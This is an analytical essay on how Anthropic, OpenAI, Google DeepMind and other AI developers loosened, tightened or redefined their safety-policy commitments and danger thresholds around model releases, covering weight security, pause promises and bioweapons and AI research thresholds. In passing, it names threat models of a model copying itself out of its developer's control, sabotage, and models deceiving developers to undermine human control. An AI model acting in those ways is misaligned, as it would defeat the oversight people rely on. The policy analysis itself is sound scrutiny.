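Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the release that Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could get access to "systems that process model weights". He thought the phrase could cover a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who works with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. The exclusion could also weaken protection against outsiders such as organised criminals, who often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

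Greenblatt also disputed the reasons in the changelog. He argued that thieves might want a model for its commercial value, and that copies could then spread to people who wanted weapons. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. He added that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models much more capable than Opus 4.

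Greenblatt's more serious suspicion was that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold. Anthropic changed the security standard a week before the launch, and Greenblatt saw little reason for it to do so if its controls already met the old one. He thought the controls probably met only the new standard. If so, Anthropic might have been in breach between the finding and 14 May.

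Greenblatt then listed ways Anthropic could have complied throughout. It might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, such as deleting all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed. A late security review might also have found a weakness, which Anthropic covered with temporary measures while it revised the policy. It was also technically possible that Anthropic decided only after 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Greenblatt hoped not, because the decision would then have come at most eight days before the release, and thought it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the standard was lower.

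Some of Anthropic's later publications help answer this question, but they don't settle it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next top model soon after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February. It therefore had about three months to find out which parts of the standard would be hard to meet. Outside auditors had reviewed its first design and suggested important improvements. By the new model's launch, employees who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying the large files would take long enough for someone to notice. This should work even against a thief already deep in the system, but the company described its limits as preliminary and expected to make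 theft "very difficult" only over time.

The most informative account comes from Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the later rewrite of the policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes confusion about what the ASL-3 security standard was supposed to achieve. Some people believed it required that even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard did not cover such employees, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets this weaker requirement even without the limits on outgoing data.

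This makes Greenblatt's suspicion more plausible. If the old footnote meant what the first group thought, Anthropic had probably not met it, and the change removed a constraint that was about to bind. The old text fits that reading fairly well, because it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. But Anthropic had promised to mitigate only "most" insider risk, and a company could argue that a few trusted engineers were the remainder. Outsiders have not seen the security assessments and do not know when Anthropic decided it could not rule out the threshold.

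The stated reasons don't explain the timing. They concern how a catastrophe might happen, and the changelog mentions no new evidence about that. Anthropic had also revised the policy six weeks earlier, on 31 March, without changing the footnote. The changelog makes theft look like a smaller part of the problem than the ASL-3 report does. In that report, Anthropic wrote that stolen weights would give an attacker the persistent, unrestricted access that was central to its threat model. The two statements are compatible, since theft could be both unlikely and very serious.

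A breach would not necessarily have delayed Opus 4, because the policy allowed equivalent interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Greenblatt did not think somewhat weaker security for this model was a big deal, and added that other companies had made worse security commitments. The objection was that nobody outside Anthropic could check.

Anthropic did a great deal to meet the rest of the standard, adding more than 100 security controls and training separate models to monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something very much like the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. The approaching requirement therefore led to safeguards that took substantial work, even though Anthropic relaxed one part of the requirement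 shortly before it took effect.

### The promise to define the next level first

In the March 2025 revision, seven weeks before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 commitment to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. The commitment was meant to ensure that Anthropic always had rules ready for the next model. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not come grouped into levels, and that keeping the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards.

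On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's news article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had been more specific, because it covered both the thresholds and the tests that would warn of ASL-4.

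Anthropic had higher thresholds in writing, and it concluded before launching Opus 4 that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards. But it had not published the detailed warning tests, and the policy allowed it to put off describing the safeguards until it was about to train or deploy a model that reached the threshold. Anthropic did not violate the policy in force on 22 May, because it had already removed the 2023 promise, though someone who relied on that promise would still have been disappointed.

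The spokesperson's reply was also incomplete, since Anthropic's changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under March 2025, not October 2024. The change was easy to miss because the summary of the March revision on Anthropic's policy web page described the new commitment without mentioning the one it replaced. Readers had to open the policy and check the changelog at the end.

It is less clear that the promise would have constrained Anthropic much. Writing down some tests takes staff time, but probably less than the security work that ASL-3 required. Anthropic may have dropped the promise for the reason it gave, that the promise was pointless. The timing is suspicious mainly because the promise was so close to falling due.

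Anthropic handled an earlier loosening more openly. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. In the same revision, it extended the deadline to six months and stopped requiring a margin of a fixed size. It argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the margin reliably. These changes removed rules that the company had just broken, but because it reported the failures alongside the changes, readers could judge its explanation.

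### From a commitment to pause to a recommendation

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safety measures those models required. It added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. GovAI notes that the policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

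Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. A new footnote allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic previously started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and commits to stronger ones only if competitors have them or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The company no longer commits on its own to protect its most dangerous future models from theft by states, and instead recommends that standard to the whole industry. It kept its existing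 ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint but no one gains by doing so alone. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

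Anthropic's announcement of the new version also described two practical difficulties. The first was that its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act, and the US government was in any case more interested in competitiveness. The second difficulty was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

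Anthropic acknowledged that it was acting before the old rules applied, writing that it had chosen to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels". It had considered defining the higher standards to be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

Karnofsky writes that many people understood Anthropic's old rules to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached certain thresholds for weapons and AI research. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it enough to have a similar effect. So Anthropic dropped the commitment when its own staff expected it could soon bind.

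Karnofsky also writes that this made the company's risk assessment feel "subject to distortive pressures". According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to find that a model had reached a higher threshold. Karnofsky, who led the revision, reports feeling the pressure, whereas the economists who studied banks had no direct evidence of what anyone at a bank intended. His account does not establish that the pressure changed any particular finding.

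Anthropic reduced the pressure on its risk assessments by dropping most of the requirements that their findings could trigger. It could instead have kept those requirements and had someone else make the findings. The new policy moves slightly in that direction by requiring outside review of some risk reports, but the reviewers only comment on Anthropic's findings.

The old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, which weakens the collective-action argument. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The rewrite therefore makes the most difference where the old exception would not have helped, for instance if Anthropic reached a threshold first but its lead was too small to count as clear.

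GovAI answers that the exception would have created a bad incentive of its own. To use it, Anthropic would have had to argue that it was adding little to the danger, and it would have been tempted to argue this even when it was false. GovAI's researchers were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, particularly because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public commitment to pause would have caused a scandal and publishing a worrying report probably would not. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything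 in return.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz examined whether Anthropic had broken promises from which it had benefited. In a second part, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models. Under the new policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic judges for itself whether an argument is strong enough, and that a company can always convince itself if it wants to badly enough.

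Karnofsky had anticipated some of this criticism. Karnofsky admitted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but argued that it was a mistake to treat every revision that makes a commitment less binding as dishonourable, because companies would then be afraid to correct bad rules. Karnofsky wanted to protect good rules from changes made for bad reasons without making every rule difficult to revise. It is difficult for outsiders to tell which reasons for a revision were the real ones.

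In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That did not restore the commitment, since a company can pause without a policy allowing it. Later that month, Anthropic did tighten its oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### A new model on the same day

On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than any the company had released. Anthropic's announcement of the new policy does not mention the model. The company controlled both dates, which raises the question of what the old policy would have required for this model.

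Anthropic removed one requirement when it was close to applying. Under the old policy, a model that could do the job of a junior Anthropic researcher required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. If Anthropic could not rule out that its next model had reached the threshold, it would have to write the affirmative case. Version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks after the Opus 4.6 assessment, removed both the requirement and the threshold.

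The change probably saved Anthropic little in the short term. Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and such a report covers much of what an affirmative case would. Protection against state-backed thieves would have been far more expensive, but it would have been required only if Mythos Preview had reached a higher threshold for weapons or AI research.

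Karnofsky had also been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic wrote the new policy for Mythos Preview, though it could still have chosen the date with the model in mind. A company that revises its rules every few months and releases models just as often will sometimes do both at about the same time by chance.

### Rules that already allow for competitors

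Other developers made fewer unconditional promises, so they have had less to loosen. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2024 footnote did not include a promise to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor.

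OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the next day but did not find that either had reached its High threshold, so the clause did not affect them. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and applied the required safeguards instead of using the clause. That counts against the idea that OpenAI wrote the clause to avoid its next obligation. The clause could still matter later, when safeguards are more expensive and more competitors have dangerous models.

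Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months before OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it paired its thresholds with recommended levels of security against theft. It described some of these protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that it might not adopt them unless other developers did too. Anthropic took much the same position a year later and drew far more criticism, because it had to withdraw a commitment that Google DeepMind had never made.

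Meta's thresholds depend partly on what other technology can do. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reserves the highest risk level, at which Meta would stop development, for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already makes the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model may no longer qualify for that level, even though Meta has not revised its policy.

xAI was late to adopt final rules. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but didn't finish it until August, about six weeks after releasing Grok 4. A search for suspicious revisions would miss this case, because xAI released a major model before it had a final policy to revise.

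### Restraint that no rule required

Anthropic has also restricted a release when its safety policy contained no threshold requiring it to. In April 2026 it did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic had at least promised to keep assessing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but GovAI points out that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyberattacks.

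On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

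These decisions are evidence against the view that Anthropic loosens its rules simply because it will not accept any delay, but weaker evidence that it would accept a long one. Karnofsky feared the old commitments could stop development for years, whereas Amodei chose a delay of weeks and let smaller-scale research continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

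## Were danger thresholds redefined as models came close to them?

Anthropic narrowed two of its most important thresholds in 2026, as it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached them. It rewrote the novel-weapons threshold in May, two days before releasing a model, and the automated-research threshold in July, a week before the cut-off date for its next risk report. By then, reaching either threshold would have required much less of the company than under its 2025 policy, so it gained less from the new wording than the timing suggests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also dropped or narrowed thresholds, but OpenAI kept the one it was about to reach. All three companies have also added thresholds.

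In the table, "unclear" means that the new wording could cover some additional models but no longer cover others.

| Date | Change | Model at the time | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating autonomous replication as a trigger for safeguards | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | Loosening |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds the automated-research threshold | Same | Tightening |
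| February 2025 | Google DeepMind drops self-replication and adds deceptive behaviour | Gemini 2.0 | Unclear |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later | Tightening |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and narrows its High level for biology | o3 and o4-mini, the next day | Mostly loosening |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Gemini 2.5 | Tightening |
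| February 2026 | Anthropic removes the lower level of its automated-research threshold | Claude Mythos Preview, in internal use from the same day | Loosening |
| April 2026 | Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would be without AI | Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the novel-weapons threshold | Claude Opus 4.8, two days later | Mostly loosening |
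| July 2026 | Anthropic also compares the pace with the fastest in the past | An unreleased internal model | Loosening |

### A trigger becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own, for instance by getting money and computers and using them to run copies of itself. A model would meet this threshold if it completed half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours.

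In October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", defined as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks of the same length. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready by then. But the result would no longer automatically require any safeguard. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed a model with these abilities did not need ASL-3 protection.

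That is plausible, since a model that can do a day's programming may be far from able to survive on the internet while people try to shut it down. But Anthropic gave no new evidence in the changelog for changing its mind. It also disclosed that it had already replaced the policy's placeholder tasks in its latest round of tests, although the old text could be read as requiring a policy update first. No later version of the policy has restored the trigger. Anthropic still considers the danger in its risk reports, where one scenario is a model copying itself out of the company's control.

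The same revision added the automated-research threshold. A model would reach it by either doing the whole job of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic or causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic defined this acceleration as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had made this computing power 2.8 times as effective each year, and that improvements after training had added another factor of three. These multiply to roughly 35-fold a year. Two years of such progress would be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

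Anthropic therefore replaced a trigger that a model might have reached fairly soon with a more distant but arguably more important one. It expected a model that met either condition to need stronger security than ASL-3 requires, enough to stop states from stealing it.

### Separate levels for a junior researcher and an acceleration

In March 2025, Anthropic divided the automated-research threshold into two levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this division. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the policy required only ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. Protection against states became a firm minimum for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research.

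Anthropic barely changed the definitions of the thresholds, but it did change what reaching them would require. It no longer expected to need protection against states at the lower level, which its models would presumably reach first, but it made the requirements at both levels more definite. It also deleted its promise to judge the researcher's job "by performance on representative tasks", which left more room for other kinds of evidence.

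In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A model would reach it by enabling people with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This change tightened the policy when Anthropic's next model was already causing concern at a lower level. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. The new threshold also required Anthropic to rule out a more serious danger before release. Anthropic had not yet described the safeguards that a model above this threshold would need, so it is hard to judge how demanding the new commitment was.

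### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level and kept only a shorter version of the acceleration test. A model would reach the threshold if Anthropic determined that the model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the overall rate of progress or that it only doubles each researcher's productivity. Productivity would probably double much sooner, because progress also depends on computing power, and a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

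Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, bases the threshold on the overall rate of progress. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold improvement in total. Doubling that rate of progress would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. This loosened the threshold for anyone who had understood the February text to be about productivity.

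Anthropic also changed the baseline for the rate from the 2018–2024 average to the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research. Automation also had to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. Anthropic added a second way to reach the threshold, by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

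The April wording is easier to meet than the February one if progress without AI has slowed since 2018–2024, and harder to meet if it has sped up, so it is unclear whether the change loosened the threshold overall. Anthropic also described the change inconsistently. It wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" to this threshold. Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview under the new wording.

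The July change is easier to classify. To meet the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much. An extended period must cover at least three generations of models.

To see the difference, suppose that before AI contributed much to research, capabilities never rose by more than 10 points a year on some agreed scale. Since then, good ideas have become harder to find, and progress would have halved to 5 points a year without AI's help. With AI's help it has stayed at 10, double what it would otherwise have been, but anyone who looked only at the results would see no acceleration. The second row of the table shows this case.

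| Points a year without AI | Points a year with AI | April 2026 speed test | July 2026 speed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | Needs 20, not met | Needs 20, not met |
| 5 | 10 | Needs 10, met | Needs 20, not met |
| 5 | 15 | Needs 10, met | Needs 20, not met |
| 10 | 20 | Needs 20, met | Needs 20, met |

Besides speed, both versions require a trend that points towards further acceleration. In April, the trend only had to be one that "could lead" to this, but since July it must be "likely to lead" to it.

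Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at a steady pace. This reasoning makes sense if the danger is that new abilities arrive too quickly for society to respond. At a constant 10 points a year, governments and safety researchers have as much time to prepare for each new generation as they had before.

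But the new rule excludes more than this reason justifies. In the third row, AI is responsible for two-thirds of progress, and progress is 50% faster than it has ever been, rather than constant or slowing. The model still does not reach the threshold.

Steady progress can also be misleading. If the slowdown came from a chip shortage that then ended, the pace could jump from 10 points a year to 20 without any improvement in the models, and Anthropic might have little time to strengthen its security. A model that doubles its owner's rate of progress is also worth stealing, even if the owner is only keeping up its old pace, and Anthropic recommends that developers protect models above this threshold from states.

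The July revision has some merit. It partly restores the standard Anthropic used until April, which compared progress with the actual pace of 2018–2024, so constant progress at that pace would not have counted then either. Outsiders can also measure a past pace, whereas nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving without AI's contribution. However, the new standard is harder to meet than the pre-April one, because it uses the fastest extended period, which is at least as fast as the average. Anthropic also decides when AI's contribution became significant, and the later it puts that date, the more of the rapid progress of recent years it can include in the baseline.

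The July change probably did not affect Anthropic's next finding. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Doubling the speed of research does not necessarily double progress, so the April test was probably not met either. But this conclusion relies on Anthropic's own estimate of its research speed. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The July revision therefore moved the threshold further away when outsiders could not be sure how close Anthropic was to it.

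### From significant help to a substitute for experts

Anthropic had already changed the novel-weapons threshold once before May 2026. In February, it extended the threshold beyond state weapons programmes to other teams with expert support, but removed nuclear and radiological weapons. It also limited the threshold to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It is unclear whether these changes broadened or narrowed the threshold overall.

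On 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report published two days later on the model's tests, shows the old and new texts side by side.

| | Before 26 May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for scarce human expertise | Loosening |
| Which work it covers | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process from design to deployment, where this would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Loosening |
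| Who uses it | For example, a team with moderate resources and expert support | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Unclear |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Tightening |

A model might let a competent team do three years of weapons development in one, but still be unable to identify which of several designs is worth pursuing. The team would still need a leading specialist for that. Such a model could have met the old threshold because it helps significantly, but it would not meet the new one because it does not replace the specialist. A model that could replace the specialist in a project to make something as deadly as COVID-19, but no deadlier, would meet only the new threshold. The revision therefore does not loosen the threshold in every case, but it excludes the model that speeds up experts, which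 seems likelier to come first.

Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" in the system card, while the policy's changelog says that it "revises" the threshold to follow the threat more closely. The system card adds that Anthropic's past arguments that models did not meet the old threshold would also show that they did not meet the new one. We would expect this if the new threshold were harder to reach, and it does not answer the more important question of whether a model below the new threshold might be above the old one.

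There is better evidence for calling the change a clarification. In April, Anthropic found Mythos Preview below the old threshold because of its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of that assessment, reports that the model could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to substitute for an expert. Anthropic's assessors therefore seem to have asked whether the model could replace specialists before the policy required them to. If so, the company revised the text to match the standard it was already applying. Still, someone who relied on the published words "significantly help" would have expected a lower threshold.

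Anthropic did not need the new wording to release Opus 4.8, because it judged the model less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which it had already found to be below the old threshold. For the same reason, it ran only automated tests for weapons risk and held no trials with human participants. But the system card mentions uncertainty about how much the model might speed up the work of people who already have the relevant expertise. The new threshold mostly excludes that kind of help, which the old one covered.

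By mid-July, Anthropic had also released the more capable Claude Mythos 5 and was using a still more capable model internally. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. "Uplift" means help beyond what people could achieve without the model, so this wording is very close to the old phrase "significantly help threat actors".

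This does not prove that the models would have met the old threshold. They "may" provide the uplift, and the old threshold also required weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic could accept that its models help with dangerous pathogens but deny that they help with weapons that destructive. Under the burden of proof in its 2025 policy, though, it would have had to rule out such help, and the word "may" suggests that it could not have done so easily.

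If Anthropic had found the old threshold met, its policy would not have required it to withdraw a model. It planned to apply its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of biological and chemical requests, identify the most worrying ways of making biological and chemical weapons, and share recommendations with policymakers. It listed protection against well-resourced thieves only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Wider filters can block legitimate scientists, but they are a small burden compared with the ASL-4 safeguards that Anthropic had expected to need under its 2025 policy. The February rewrite of the policy, three months before the threshold changed, had removed most of the pressure to change it.

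Anthropic also introduced protections aimed at novel weapons when it released Mythos 5 and its more widely available version, Claude Fable 5, even though it had found both below the threshold. That counts against the idea that it narrowed the threshold mainly to avoid these protections. The threshold's wording still matters, because a company can withdraw a voluntary protection more easily than one its policy calls for.

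The new threshold also affects which weaknesses count as evidence that a model falls below it. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, found that most of the case for placing that model below the threshold depended on its poor strategic judgment, lack of expert-level ideas and badly calibrated technical advice. These weaknesses are good evidence that a model cannot replace a leading specialist, but weaker evidence that it cannot help one.

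### What OpenAI dropped and what it kept

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework rated each of four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025 the company removed the low and medium ratings and dropped persuasion from the framework. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, along with autonomous replication, to a list of topics for further research, which do not trigger safeguards.

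In biology, a model previously qualified as High if it could either help someone with basic training create a known threat or enable an expert to develop a new one. OpenAI kept the criterion about novices at High, but moved the one about experts up to Critical and limited it to highly dangerous new threats. A model that helped an expert develop a new but less dangerous pathogen could therefore have been High under the old text and below High under the new one.

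OpenAI also added a comparison with the tools available in 2021. This makes the threshold stricter because a developer can't argue that its new model falls below it just by adding little to what existing chatbots offer.

A simple explanation based on self-interest does not fit the timing. Two months before the revision, OpenAI had said that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. To avoid the approaching constraint, it would have needed to weaken the provision about novices, but it left that provision largely intact and later applied it to ChatGPT Agent.

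Persuasion is a more suspicious case. In February 2025, OpenAI decided not to offer the model behind its deep research tool to outside developers while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. It dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April and made deep research available to developers in June. But OpenAI had rated the model only medium risk for persuasion, and the old framework allowed it to release medium-risk models. OpenAI said it would handle the problem in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its models for political campaigning.

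OpenAI also rewrote its Critical level for AI research. In 2023, a model would have reached it by conducting AI research fully autonomously. Since April 2025, a model must either be a superhuman research scientist or have helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. This looks like a loosening, because a model that works autonomously at the level of an ordinary researcher would have met the old definition but might not meet the new one.

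OpenAI's speed test is simpler than Anthropic's because it compares progress with 2024. OpenAI does not have to estimate how fast progress would be without AI, and outsiders can roughly check the result from release dates. But the test requires a fivefold acceleration rather than the doubling in Anthropic's, and it can show that the threshold has been reached only after months of very rapid progress.

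### Google DeepMind's changing list

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves. It had separate levels for helping amateurs make known biological weapons and for helping experts make new ones. In February 2025, Google DeepMind removed the self-replication level and merged the biological ones into a single level for models that could substantially help people with few resources cause mass casualties. The merged level no longer explicitly covered experts who wanted to make new weapons. OpenAI made the same change to its High level two months later. Google DeepMind also added levels for models that might be able to deceive their developers and undermine human control.

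The company also changed its test for automated research. In 2024 it gave the example of a model that makes algorithms improve three times as fast. In 2025 it referred instead to overall AI progress doubling from its 2020–2024 rate. The two figures measure different things, so it is hard to tell whether the change raised or lowered the bar.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so total progress is ninefold. If algorithms improved three times as fast, they would become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as efficient in a year. Computing power would still triple, so total progress would be 27 × 3 = 81-fold, which Anthropic calls double the rate. Google DeepMind's two tests are therefore equally demanding at these growth rates. The 2025 test would be harder to meet if computing power contributed more than algorithms, and easier if algorithms contributed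 more.

In September 2025 the company removed the figure of two and referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, which leaves more to its own judgment. In the same version, it tightened the weapons level by extending it to cover help for people with moderate resources. It did this when a model was already close to the threshold, a month after reporting that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for such weapons. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, which is much the same risk.

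### Should a pending decision raise the bar for a change?

Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), argues that developers should need much better reasons to loosen a rule when it is about to apply. Companies rushing towards a release will find rationalisations, and deciding in advance is meant to guard against them. Mowshowitz would therefore like developers to honour a threshold even when they have come to think that a particular model should not count, and to accept some real downsides of doing so.

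Mowshowitz would let companies loosen their rules in some cases, because a company that could never relax a rule would not write a strict one. He finds Anthropic's new definition for automated research hard to follow but acceptable. In the new definition for novel weapons, he considers the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring all the others.

The usual reply is that companies wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew what to measure. Anthropic said this about autonomous replication, and it admits that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". People also tend to notice ambiguity in a definition only when they have to apply it to a real model, so honest corrections will often come just before a decision. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both stopped using autonomous replication as a trigger within six months of Anthropic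 doing so, which suggests that the original idea had problems and wasn't dropped only for one company's convenience.

This reply is a good defence of the April revision, in which Anthropic had to choose between two readings of an ambiguous sentence, but a weaker defence of the change to the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic could have made the vague phrase "significantly help" precise by stating how much help was significant. Instead, it changed the kind of help that counted, and did not mention any discovery that a shortage of experts was the main barrier. It also had no obvious need to make the change two days before a release that, by its own account, did not depend on it.

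Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a leading developer to find a way around a threshold if the model that technically crossed it seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed one even if it has not. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about what to release. But if he is right, those decisions depend on the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time, which the thresholds were supposed to make less important.

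## Did capability findings and risk ratings follow what depended on them?

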